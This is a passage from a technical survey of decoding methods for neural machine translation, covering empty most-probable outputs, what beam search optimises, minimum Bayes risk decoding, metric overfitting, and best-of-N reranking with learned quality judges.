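The larger cause, according to Shi and his co-authors, is that every translation ends with the same symbol, which the network represents with the same list of numbers whatever the translation's length. The network has to learn to give this symbol a high probability at plausible endings and a low one everywhere else. Where the right length is hard to predict, it gives some probability to lengths that never occurred in training, including zero.

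They tested this by giving each length its own end symbol, 512 in all. The share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5% for German–English and to 2.0% for English–German. The log probability of ending immediately dropped from about −9 to −31 for German–English and −20 for English–German. But the translations were still too short, with 74% and 86% as many tokens as the references, so the shared end symbol explains most of the empty translations but not all of the preference for short ones.

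Making target lengths more predictable also reduced empty outputs. Without label smoothing, 42.5% of the English–German outputs were empty. When Shi and his co-authors kept only the training pairs with the most common target lengths for each source length, the share fell to 20.0% with a mild filter and 1.0% with a stricter one.

### Tasks with many good answers

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar proposed the broader explanation that exact search fails on tasks with many acceptable outputs. They compared translation with grammatical error correction, where a sentence with a spelling mistake may have only one sensible correction. They measured the number of acceptable answers indirectly, by counting the edits needed to turn one human answer into another and dividing by the average length. Translations differed from each other far more than corrections did.

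The translation and correction networks were Transformers of the same design, trained without label smoothing. Translation quality peaked at a beam of 4 and then fell sharply, while correction quality levelled off at a beam of about 10. Beam search made no search errors on corrections with beams wider than 10, but in translation even a beam of 500 failed to find the mode, the most probable output, for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. In correction, the mode held 40% of the probability on average, so it was far more representative of the network's distribution than in translation.

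This shows that neither beam search nor the Transformer produces bad modes on every task. It is weaker evidence that the number of good answers is the cause. A corrected sentence is usually about as long as the original, so the correction network is also much less uncertain about when to stop, and Shi and colleagues consider that uncertainty decisive. Within English–German translation, the correlation between a sentence's measured ambiguity and greedy decoding's search errors was only 0.24.

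Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, explain how ambiguity could lead to a bad mode even if the network had learned its training distribution perfectly. Suppose a source text has M equally likely good outputs, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good output then has a probability of (1 − ε)/M and each bad one ε/10, so the mode is bad whenever

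$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{M}$$

With 20 good translations, that takes more than a third of the data. With 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs, as there might be for the abstract of a scientific paper, a fraction of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. This extends the argument that Ott and colleagues made about copied sentences. An empty or otherwise useless mode therefore doesn't prove that training went wrong, and what the literature calls model error may only be a result of choosing the mode as the decoder's target.

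Contaminated data can't fully explain empty translations, though, because Shi's English–German training set contained none. The network still assigned them a probability of about one in 12,000. As in Yoshida's calculation, that was higher than the probability of any single good translation of a long sentence, but here it came from the way the network generalised.

Yoshida and colleagues also disagree that high-probability text is bound to be poor. They ran exact search on a Chinese–English network and found that the most probable translation was empty for 57.7% of sentences. They then looked for the most probable translation of each length up to 12 tokens. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation scored −7.91, and the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", scored −9.60. When the length allowed a full sentence, the most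 probable translation was nearly always fluent and relevant.

For realistic lengths, they added a small network that predicts from a partial translation whether it will end at the desired length. The decoder ranks each candidate by

$$S'(y_{1:t}) = \log p(y_{1:t} \mid x) + \log p(\text{desired length} \mid y_{1:t}, x)$$

With a beam of 5 and the length of the reference as the target, this method found a more probable translation in 62.5% of cases than ordinary beam search forced to the same length, and a less probable one in 26.4%. BLEURT, a trained metric, rose from 59.9 to 63.9, while BLEU barely changed. Better search therefore improved the translations by one measure once the objective excluded short ones, though the experiment took the correct length from the human translation.

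Random sampling has the opposite weakness. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample contains about ten mistakes, while the mode contains none because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for each word.

### Exact search in large language models

The same paper applied exact search to LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of them. That rate was much lower for two versions of the model that others had trained further to answer instructions, at 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. But even when their modes weren't empty, they were sometimes bad. Alpaca's most probable answer to 46 of the instructions was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the instruction.

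These 2023 models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the results don't show how often a current model's mode is empty. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) offers indirect evidence. It compared the probabilities that each model gave to its own greedy answer and to the correct answer on one puzzle. Every model tested gave its own answer the higher probability, so the mistake was a model error. But comparing two answers to one puzzle doesn't show what the mode was.

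Current systems also seldom search for the mode of a whole text. Greedy decoding, which can miss it, remains widely used, according to *Beyond Tokens*. Low-temperature sampling doesn't aim for it either, because it sharpens the probabilities of each next token separately, as *When are likely answers right?* (2026) points out. A model could therefore have a useless mode without any user noticing.

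### What beam search might be optimising

If the most probable translation is so often useless, the success of narrow beams needs another explanation. Meister and colleagues looked for an objective that beam search does maximise. They began with the surprise of each token, defined as its negative log probability:

$$u_t(w) = -\log p(w \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

They then subtracted a penalty R from the translation's log probability, with a weight λ:

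$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \big[\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda R(y)\big]$$

For greedy decoding, the penalty compares each chosen token with the least surprising one available at that step:

$$R(y) = \sum_t \Big(u_t(y_t) - \min_w u_t(w)\Big)^2$$

When λ is 0, this is ordinary exact search. As λ grows without limit, the penalty outweighs any gain from choosing a token other than the most probable next one, so the best-scoring output is the one greedy decoding returns. A similar penalty on sets of k partial translations reproduces beam search.

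In the 20-token example, every token of the good translation is the most probable one at its step, so its penalty is zero. The empty translation uses a token with a surprise of 3.91 where one with 0.22 was available, so its penalty is about 13.6. The good translation ranks above the empty one once λ exceeds roughly 0.04. Copies of the source have a similar weakness, because their first token is very surprising and the later ones are hardly surprising at all.

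Meister and her co-authors connect this to uniform information density, a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. For example, a speaker can leave out "that" in "How big is the family that you cook for?", but including it signals the coming clause before its content arrives, so no single word carries too much information. On their account, beam search works because discarding improbable partial translations keeps the amount of information per word fairly even, and people like such text.

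When exact search included the penalty, increasing the penalty's weight, λ, raised BLEU to nearly the level of the best beam search, and translations with more evenly spread surprise scored higher. In a second test, on 1,000 English–French sentences, ordinary beam search fell from 36.42 BLEU with a beam of 5 to 14.66 with a beam of 500. The best penalised objective still scored 36.35 with a beam of 500.

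The results support the penalty better than they support the theory about evenness. Meister and colleagues also tried penalties that measure unevenness directly, through the variance of the surprises or the difference between neighbouring ones, but these performed worst. The more successful penalties also lower the score for high surprise itself. Plain length normalisation, which has nothing to do with evenness, also stayed above 35 BLEU at a beam of 500. So avoiding very improbable tokens may matter more than spreading surprise evenly.

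It is also easy to find an objective for any deterministic program by giving a score of 1 to whatever it returns and 0 to everything else. A proof that beam search maximises some objective is therefore not very informative by itself. The experiments are stronger evidence because a different search procedure, built to maximise the proposed objective, also produced good translations.

An ordinary beam search decoder compares log probabilities and has no code that measures evenness. Under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, its objective is therefore probability. But that objective is a bad guide to the system's behaviour. Maximising probability exactly would give an empty output for half of Stahlberg and Byrne's test set, where the beam of 10 gave none, so a decoder that fully achieved its objective would be useless. The good translations depended on how much of the search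 the decoder left undone, which engineers had set by choosing the beam widths that gave the best translations.

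## Minimum Bayes risk decoding: choosing the translation that agrees most with the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding ranks translations by how well they agree with each other, rather than by the network's probabilities as beam search and exact search do. The decoder samples a pool of translations from the network, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. An empty translation resembles almost nothing else in the pool, so it usually isn't chosen even when it is the network's most probable output.

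### From expected utility to an average over samples

The rule comes from decision theory, which handles uncertainty by weighting the value of each possible result by its probability. In translation, the uncertainty is about what a good human translator would write. Let u(h, r) be the utility of outputting the candidate h when the right translation is r. In practice, u is an automatic metric that compares h with r as if r were a human reference.

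Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, derive the decoder in three steps. The ideal rule takes a set of candidates C and picks the one with the highest expected utility over everything a human might write:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \sum_{r} P_{\text{human}}(r \mid x)\, u(h, r)$$

Nobody knows the human probabilities, so the second step puts the network's own p(r | x) in their place. The sum still runs over every possible string, so the third step replaces it with an average over M translations, y₁ to y_M, sampled from the network:

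$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} u(h, y_j)$$

These samples, called pseudo-references, stand in for human references. Most systems use the same N samples as both candidates and pseudo-references. The method's name comes from statistics, where "risk" means expected loss, so the candidate with the highest expected utility has the lowest risk.

The last formula no longer contains the network's probabilities, but they still affect the result because a more probable translation appears more often among the samples. Freitag and colleagues therefore keep duplicates in the pool. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, removed duplicates so that no candidate could gain from matching copies of itself, and report that keeping them would not have affected their results.

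Each substitution can go wrong. The network's distribution may be too far from that of human translators, and the metric may be unreliable when the reference is a poor sample. Even a candidate that scores well against real human references may be worse than its score indicates, because the decoder picked it for that score and metrics are less reliable on unusual text. In this last failure, called metric overfitting, the optimised score rises more than real quality does.

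### A worked example

Suppose a network translating "Il pleut" puts all its probability on four outputs. The most probable is the mistranslation "He is crying", which would be right for "Il pleure". The other three are paraphrases of the correct translation. Let the utility be 1 between identical texts, 0.8 between two different paraphrases, and 0.1 between the wrong output and any of the others.

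| Output | Probability | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is crying | 0.30 | 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.1 | 0.37 |
| It is raining | 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 | 0.64 |
| It's raining | 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 | 0.64 |
| It rains | 0.20 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 | 0.63 |

The mode has the lowest expected utility. The correct translations have a combined probability of 0.70, and the utility function gives each of them partial credit for its similarity to the others, which raises their scores. MBR returns one of the two that tie for the highest score, 0.64.

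The result depends on the utility function scoring paraphrases as similar. If it scored two different paraphrases below 0.2, MBR would choose the wrong output, even with the same network and probabilities. If the utility were 1 for identical texts and 0 for everything else, each output's expected utility would equal its own probability, so MBR would return the mode. Searching for the most probable translation is therefore MBR with this utility function.

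A utility function can fail to give partial credit in less obvious ways. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) applied MBR to language models that mark the mistakes in a translation, where each candidate is a set of marked passages. When a pseudo-reference marks no mistakes, the usual similarity score for this task gives 0 to every candidate that marks any, whether it marks one small slip or a dozen serious errors. The researchers designed a smoother score that distinguishes between such candidates.

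Outputs that agree can also all be wrong. If the three similar outputs in the table shared a mistake and the fourth were the correct translation, MBR would compute the same scores and return the mistake. The samples all come from one network, so their agreement is not independent evidence that a translation is correct.

The network supplies both the candidate translations and the probabilities, which in decision theory serve as beliefs about the right answer. An engineer chooses the utility function from metrics that other people designed or trained. Under the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, the MBR decoder is an optimiser, since its code compares candidates by an explicit objective and keeps the best. But that objective, expected utility, combines the chosen metric with the network's distribution, and replacing either one can change the output.

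### What the comparisons cost

When N samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, the decoder computes N² utilities, which is 16,384 for 128 samples and a million for 1,000. If the metric is a neural network, this can take more computation than generating the translations. Picking the best candidate with a metric that needs no reference takes only N scores.

Programmers can avoid much of this computation. COMET first turns each sentence into a list of numbers and then compares those lists, so Amrhein and Sennrich ran the slow first stage once per sentence and only the fast second stage for every pair. Freitag and colleagues kept 1,000 candidates but compared each with only five pseudo-references, which cut the number of comparisons from a million to 5,000. The output still scored far above beam search output on BLEURT, the trained metric they were maximising.

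Cutting the number of candidates did more harm than cutting the number of pseudo-references. This makes sense because extra pseudo-references make the estimate of each candidate's expected utility more accurate, while a larger candidate set gives the decoder more translations to choose from, including more that score higher than they should.

The number of candidates MBR needs varies from sentence to sentence. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, sampled 1,024 translations per sentence from four language models, translating from English into Spanish, Russian and German. With one of the models, about 60% of the sentences got at least 95% of the gain from all 1,024 candidates with only 128, while many others continued to improve. Sentences on which the network was less certain of its next tokens tended to gain more from MBR (correlations of 0.57 to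 0.69), but this uncertainty correlated only weakly with how many candidates a sentence needed (0.13 to 0.23).

Those gains were measured with COMET-22, which was also the utility function. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues acknowledge that their MBR results therefore show progress on the decoder's own objective and may not carry over to other metrics. In the older work, Freitag and colleagues saw no sign that their scores would stop rising beyond 1,000 candidates, whereas beam search usually stops improving below a width of 10. The same caution applies to this apparent contrast, because their scores also came from the metric that the decoder was maximising.

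### Neural metrics as the utility

Speech recognition researchers were using MBR in the 1990s, and Shankar Kumar and William Byrne brought it to machine translation in 2004. The phrase-based systems of that time used word-matching metrics such as BLEU as its utility functions. When neural networks replaced these systems, most systems switched to beam search, and MBR attracted little attention until 2020, when Eikema and Aziz proposed running it on random samples.

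Freitag and colleagues then tried neural metrics as the utility. They trained a network of 375 million parameters to translate between English and German, drew 1,000 samples per sentence, and ran MBR with several metrics. BLEU and chrF match surface text, with chrF comparing short sequences of characters instead of words. YiSi matches words by the similarity of their representations in a language model. BLEURT, which they tried in two versions, is a network trained to predict human ratings. Professional translators then marked the errors in each output. A major error counted 5 points and most minor ones 1, so lower totals are better.

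| English–German output | BLEU | BLEURT | Log probability | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 4 | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.66 |
| A second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.39 |

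Among the MBR systems, only the two using BLEURT were significantly better than beam search. They also had the lowest BLEU scores and the least probable outputs. The translators found fewer major errors with the second BLEURT version than with beam search. Cases of terminology that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, and omissions fell from 18 to 7. For German–English, MBR with BLEURT again had the lowest error scores, but the differences were small, with all the outputs scoring between 0.27 and 0.45.

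One German sentence shows why less probable translations can be better. In it, an outbreak comes "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that everyone could see it coming. Beam search returned "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", with a log probability of −2.8. Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and the network gave both versions a log probability of around −18. MBR with BLEU stayed close to the beam search output. BLEU matches words, so it favours the most common wording, which is most likely to match the pseudo-references. BLEURT can give a high score to a different wording with the same meaning.

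The table also shows signs of metric overfitting. BLEURT gave 79.0 to the output of MBR decoding with BLEURT and 75.6 to the second human translation, while the translators gave the human translation less than a quarter of the MBR output's error score. The newer BLEURT also raised the BLEURT score more than the older one did, without lowering the error score.

The overfitting was clear when Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker network of 93 million parameters and asked professionals to rate the output from 0 to 6. MBR raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 for beam search to 3.55. With the larger network, MBR had raised the human rating from 4.47 to 4.67. MBR can only return a translation that the network has generated, and a weak network produces worse candidates and pseudo-references.

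### Wrong numbers and misspelt names

MBR picks translations that a metric scores highly, so it can also be used to find the metric's faults. Amrhein and Sennrich used it this way on two versions of COMET, released for the WMT contests of 2020 and 2021. They drew 100 samples per sentence from networks translating between German and English, then used different metrics to choose from the same samples.

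One German sentence says that a musician named Green left a band in 1970. MBR returned a translation with the right year when the utility was chrF++, a variant of chrF, but with COMET it returned "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In another case, COMET selected a translation that misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". In several such cases, most of the samples had the correct number or name, so the network had put most of its probability on the right answer, but the utility function gave that almost no weight.

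Amrhein and Sennrich counted these errors by comparing the numbers in each source sentence with those in its translation, then checking the mismatches by hand to exclude harmless ones such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU as the utility, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. For names of people, they measured the overlap with a human translation on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. In English–German output, beam search scored 70, while MBR decoding scored 62 with either BLEU or chrF++ as the utility, and 54 and 53 with the two COMETs.

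Some of the damage comes from sampling, since the MBR output matched fewer numbers and names than beam search even when the metric was BLEU or chrF++. The rest must come from COMET, because the candidates were the same for every metric.

In a second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich tested COMET's sensitivity to single errors by changing one detail in a human translation and recording how far its average COMET score against the 100 samples fell. The score fell by 0.037 on average when they changed a number, 0.068 when they changed a name, and 0.232 when they changed an ordinary noun. Replacing the translation with a second, equally acceptable human translation moved the score by 0.111 on average, up or down. A candidate with a wrong year can therefore easily outscore a correct one if COMET scores its phrasing slightly higher.

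The poor quality of the pseudo-references doesn't explain this. When human translations replaced them, every change lowered the score more, but changing a noun still lowered it about five times as much as changing a number.

Retraining COMET only partly fixed the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with corrupted numbers and names, and gave them lower ratings than the 640,000 originals they were added to. When they lowered the ratings most, the errors became less frequent, but on every measure either BLEU or chrF++ still worked better as the utility. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which a little extra training may not undo.

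These results cover two early versions of COMET and one language pair, so the error rates don't carry over to later metrics, but they show how decoding can expose a flaw that evaluation missed. In the 2021 WMT comparison of metrics, COMET mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. The translations in each test pair differed in only one detail, while a decoder chooses among candidates that differ in many ways.

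### Does a lower BLEU score show overfitting?

The same pattern appears across many metrics in more recent work, though its meaning is less clear. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) ran MBR on the English–German test set from WMT 2022. They sampled 256 candidates per sentence from M2M100, a multilingual translation model with 418 million parameters, and tried five metrics as the utility. With COMET as the utility, the COMET score rose by 8.0 points over output chosen without MBR, while BLEU fell by 0.5. They describe the BLEU loss as a side effect of overfitting.

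Points on different metrics are not comparable, but the paper also reports the best score that any selection from the same pool could have reached on each metric. Dividing the actual change by the largest possible gain puts the metrics on one scale:

| Metric | Change with COMET as utility | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | +8.0 | 75% |
| COMETKiwi | +4.9 | 56% |
| BLEURT | +3.3 | 24% |
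| BERTScore | +0.9 | 13% |
| chrF | +0.5 | 4% |
| BLEU | −0.5 | −3% |

COMETKiwi is COMET's reference-free relative, and BERTScore compares words through a language model's representations of them. It is odd to call this result damage, because BLEU was the only metric that fell. Even chrF, which also measures surface overlap, rose slightly. Soetedjo and colleagues also averaged all the metrics other than the utility, and COMET had the best average of their five utility functions.

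A small drop in word overlap is also weak evidence that a translation is worse. In the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, BLEU fell by 5 to 9 points in the systems whose output the professional translators found better. A decoder that chooses less common wording will match fewer words in the reference, whether or not the wording is good.

However, the gains on other metrics don't prove that the whole improvement is real. The shares in the table shrink roughly as the metrics become less like COMET, as expected if part of the improvement shows up only on COMET and similar metrics. BLEURT and COMET were both trained on human ratings collected at WMT, so they may overrate the same kinds of text.

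Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) provide direct evidence of this problem in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro for 14 language pairs and selected among them with 17 metrics. When they selected with one trained metric, other trained metrics scored the results higher than greedy decoding. But human raters, who evaluated a subset of the systems, found that those using a single metric were no better than greedy decoding. The raters didn't see MBR output selected with BLEURT, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier result in BLEURT's favour.

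Soetedjo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human evaluation. Their results show that MBR raises the metric it maximises more than it raises the other metrics, but the results can't show how much of the eight-point COMET gain a reader would notice.

### Remedies and what they assume

**Mixing metrics.** Kovacs and colleagues combine several metrics. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the decoder returns the candidate with the lowest average rank. Ranking avoids converting between the metrics' scales but discards the size of the differences between candidates. The most successful combination included every metric whose licence allowed commercial use, both trained and word-matching. Human raters scored it best of all the systems overall and significantly better than greedy decoding.

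The method assumes that the metrics make different mistakes, so that a translation that exploits one metric ranks poorly on the others. Some evidence supports this, since mixtures that contained no XCOMET or CometKiwi metrics still produced better scores on those metrics than any single metric from outside the two families. The earlier results on numbers suggest one reason to include simple metrics, because BLEU and chrF++ are more sensitive to a changed number than to a changed noun, while COMET is more sensitive to the noun. But if all the metrics miss the same kind of error, averaging their ranks does not correct for it.

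A mixture also takes longer to compute, since every metric needs its own set of comparisons. Kovacs and colleagues therefore tried a two-stage version in which reference-free metrics first cut the pool. Reducing 128 candidates to 32 lowers the number of pairwise comparisons per metric from 16,384 to 1,024.

**Low-rank smoothing.** The method that Soetedjo and colleagues propose, SVD-MBR, keeps a single metric and cleans up its scores. The N² utilities form a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, and ordinary MBR picks the row with the highest average. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a table M as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength:

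$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i \, a_i b_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern assigns one number to every candidate (in $a_i$) and one to every pseudo-reference (in $b_i$), and each cell of its table is the product of the two. The weight $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's strength. SVD-MBR standardises the scores, keeps only the strongest one, two or three patterns, and averages each row of the resulting table.

Smoothing assumes that real agreement makes up the strong patterns and that the metric's errors are scattered noise. This is reasonable for a metric that occasionally gives one pair of sentences a wildly wrong score, but not for one with a consistent bias. If a wrong year barely changes the COMET score in any comparison, that insensitivity is part of the strong pattern, and smoothing will preserve it.

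With COMET as the utility, 256 pseudo-references and two patterns, smoothing raised COMET by 0.17 points, BLEURT by 0.13 and COMETKiwi by 0.12, and lowered BLEU by 0.05. If smoothing had removed overfitting to COMET, one would expect the COMET score to fall. A simpler explanation is that smoothing gave a steadier estimate of expected COMET, so the decoder maximised the same objective slightly better. The results with BLEURT as the utility and one pattern fit the paper's account better, because BLEURT fell by 1.0 and BLEU rose by 0.6.

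Smoothing improved some translations and worsened others. For "My water heater is set pretty low", ordinary MBR with COMET returned a German sentence about the water temperature being low, and smoothing restored the heater and its setting. For "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?", with BLEU as the utility, smoothing replaced an adequate translation with one that repeats the same word, "Zölle oder Zölle".

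**Comparing in both directions.** Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, start from the fact that metrics such as BLEU and COMET can give a different score when the candidate and the reference change places. BLEU's brevity penalty, for instance, applies only when the candidate is the shorter text. Ordinary MBR uses only one direction. The new version adds the other and gives each of four terms an adjustable weight:

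$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{j} \sqrt{P(y_j \mid h)^{\alpha}\, P(h)^{\beta}\, P(h \mid y_j)^{\gamma}\, P(y_j)^{\delta}}$$

In this formula the P terms are metric scores rescaled to add up to 1, not the network's next-token probabilities. P(h | y_j) is the candidate's score against a pseudo-reference, P(y_j | h) is the pseudo-reference's score against the candidate, and the other two terms are overall weights for the candidate and the pseudo-reference.

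Setting α and β to 0 and γ and δ to 1 doesn't strictly give back ordinary MBR. According to the paper it does, because the square root doesn't affect the ranking, but the root is inside the sum and can change which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate has values of 0.40 and 0 on two pseudo-references and another has 0.18 on both. The first wins on the plain sums, 0.40 to 0.36, but the second wins on the sums of the roots, 0.85 to 0.63. The root favours candidates that agree moderately with many pseudo-references over those that agree strongly with a few.

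The method assumes that the reverse comparison carries extra information about quality. Sakai and colleagues tested this by trying nine values for each weight, or 6,561 combinations, on translation between English and German, Japanese and Chinese. Raising α, the weight on the reverse comparison, steadily lowered results for BLEU and chrF, and for COMET once α passed 0.25. It helped only for BERTScore, up to an α of about 1.25 or 1.5. But the paper lists BERTScore as a metric that gives the same score in both directions, so the improvement presumably came from the rescaling, not the reverse comparison.

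The choice of weights also brings back metric bias. Sakai and colleagues judged the combinations with the same four metrics they used as utilities, so a weighting that favoured translations with errors a metric misses would have looked like an improvement.

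## Reranking by quality estimation: picking the best of N with a learned judge

MBR decoding relies partly on the translation model to judge quality, because it favours translations that agree with that model's samples. Quality estimation (QE) reranking, also called best-of-N, uses a separate judge instead. The decoder samples N translations and returns the one that a QE metric scores highest.

Reranking by quality estimation needs only N scores, whereas MBR may need N² comparisons, but this advantage is smaller when a large language model generates the candidates. In tests by Chen and colleagues, generating 512 candidates took an average of 53.5 seconds per source text, while comparing them by MBR took 1.4 seconds.

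In QE reranking, the objective lies wholly outside the translation model. In MBR, a mistake can win because many samples contain it. QE reranking doesn't count how often a translation appears in the pool, so one good candidate beats 63 copies of a bad one if the judge scores it higher. The translation model still determines which candidates are available, but that constraint weakens as N grows. With unlimited samples, every string with a probability above zero would appear, and the decoder would return the one the judge scored highest.

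### How much the selection can change

The judge can pick a translation only if the model generates it. If the model generates a translation with probability p, the chance that it appears among N candidates is at most Np, so reranking can make it at most N times as likely to be the output. This raises its log-probability by at most log₂ N bits, which is 3 bits for 8 candidates, 6 for 64 and 10 for 1,024.

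A reranker can choose only from the sampled pool, which protects it from some of the failures of exact search. Shi and colleagues' English–German network gave the empty translation a probability of about one in 12,000, so it would appear in only about 4% of pools of 512 samples. Even then, the judge would have to score it above every other candidate.

The average change is smaller than the maximum. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much more likely reranking has made each output and averages it over the reranker's outputs. To calculate it, rank all possible translations by the judge's score, and let u be the share of the model's probability that lies on translations scoring no higher than the one returned. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, so the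 divergence is

$$D = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With 64 candidates this is 3.17 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or about 4.6 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper limit, although many papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally probable outputs, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because once the better output appears in almost every pool, extra samples change almost nothing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same limit for KL divergence and adds limits for other measures.

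The formula is accurate when the model's samples rarely repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples without a repeat for nearly half of their English–German sentences, so the formula should be close for those at N = 64. Its value may be far too high for a short sentence with one obvious translation.

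Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected output beats a fresh sample on the judge's score at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 98.5% for N = 64. Any judge that rarely gives two outputs the same score comes close to this limit, even if it scores at random, so a high win rate on the judge's own scores is not evidence that the translations are better.

### When more search lowers quality

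Suppose that, among the candidates for one sentence, the judge's score and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a candidate with a score of s has an expected quality of ρs. The expected quality of the highest-scoring candidate is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. The table uses a correlation of 0.5.

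| N | Most bits | Divergence limit (nats) | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality with a rare flaw in the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 9 | 5.24 | 3.04 | 1.52 | −0.29 |

Without the flaw, quality rises half as fast as the score but keeps rising, so an imperfect judge is not enough to make further search harmful. Let m(s) be the average quality of the candidates that score s. Adding candidates cannot lower the highest score, so expected quality can fall only if m(s) decreases somewhere as s increases. For a large pool, this must happen among the highest scores, where the judge's overestimates must grow faster than the scores.

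The last column adds a flaw of this kind. One candidate in 1,000 contains something that makes the judge score it above every ordinary candidate, although its true quality is 3 standard deviations below average. Such a candidate appears in under 1% of pools of 8, 6% of pools of 64 and 40% of pools of 512. As the pool grows, the quality of the selected candidate rises at first and then drops below that of a single random sample. A test of the judge on a few hundred typical translations would probably miss the flaw.

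Dalal and colleagues' formula for reasoning steps predicted that purely random errors could make a larger pool harmful. It assumes one correct candidate and a growing number of wrong ones. When a decoder samples translations independently, good candidates increase along with bad ones, so random errors of constant size reduce the benefit of search without reversing it.

### Up to 1,024 candidates

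In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested this with up to 1,024 sampled translations per sentence, using CometKiwi-22 as the judge. The translations came from Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. "Test-time scaling" means using more computation when running a model, rather than training a larger one.

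On six well-resourced language pairs, trained metrics other than the judge kept rising all the way to 1,024 candidates. BLEU and ChrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. To find out which trend to believe, Tan and colleagues asked four bilingual annotators to rate English–Japanese output on 50 segments for each model size:

| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
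|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference translations scored 73.5. The ratings are good evidence that reranking helped, especially with the smaller models, and that the late decline in BLEU misrepresented the overall effect. They can't show whether 1,024 candidates were better than 64, since the annotators saw only the two extremes. Tan and colleagues also write that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with one. That holds for each model against the next size up, but the 3-billion model's best of 1,024 scored below single samples from the two largest models.

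Their English–Chinese results suggest that the judge becomes less reliable at high scores. If every metric rose in proportion to the judge's score, about 44% of the total gain would come from the first 8 candidates under the normal model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the actual share was 56% on XCOMET, which belongs to the same family of metrics as the judge, 72% on MetricX and 83% on Remedy. Later candidates therefore contributed a larger share of the gain on XCOMET than on the other two metrics. Some of the difference may come from the metrics' scales, which needn't be linear in quality.

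On English–Icelandic, a pair with much less training data, more search clearly made the translations worse. ChrF++ fell substantially as N grew for every model except the largest, while all the trained metrics kept rising. For one source sentence about the oversight of jails, the output with one sample was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30. The best of 256 had a long stretch of Chinese in the middle and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

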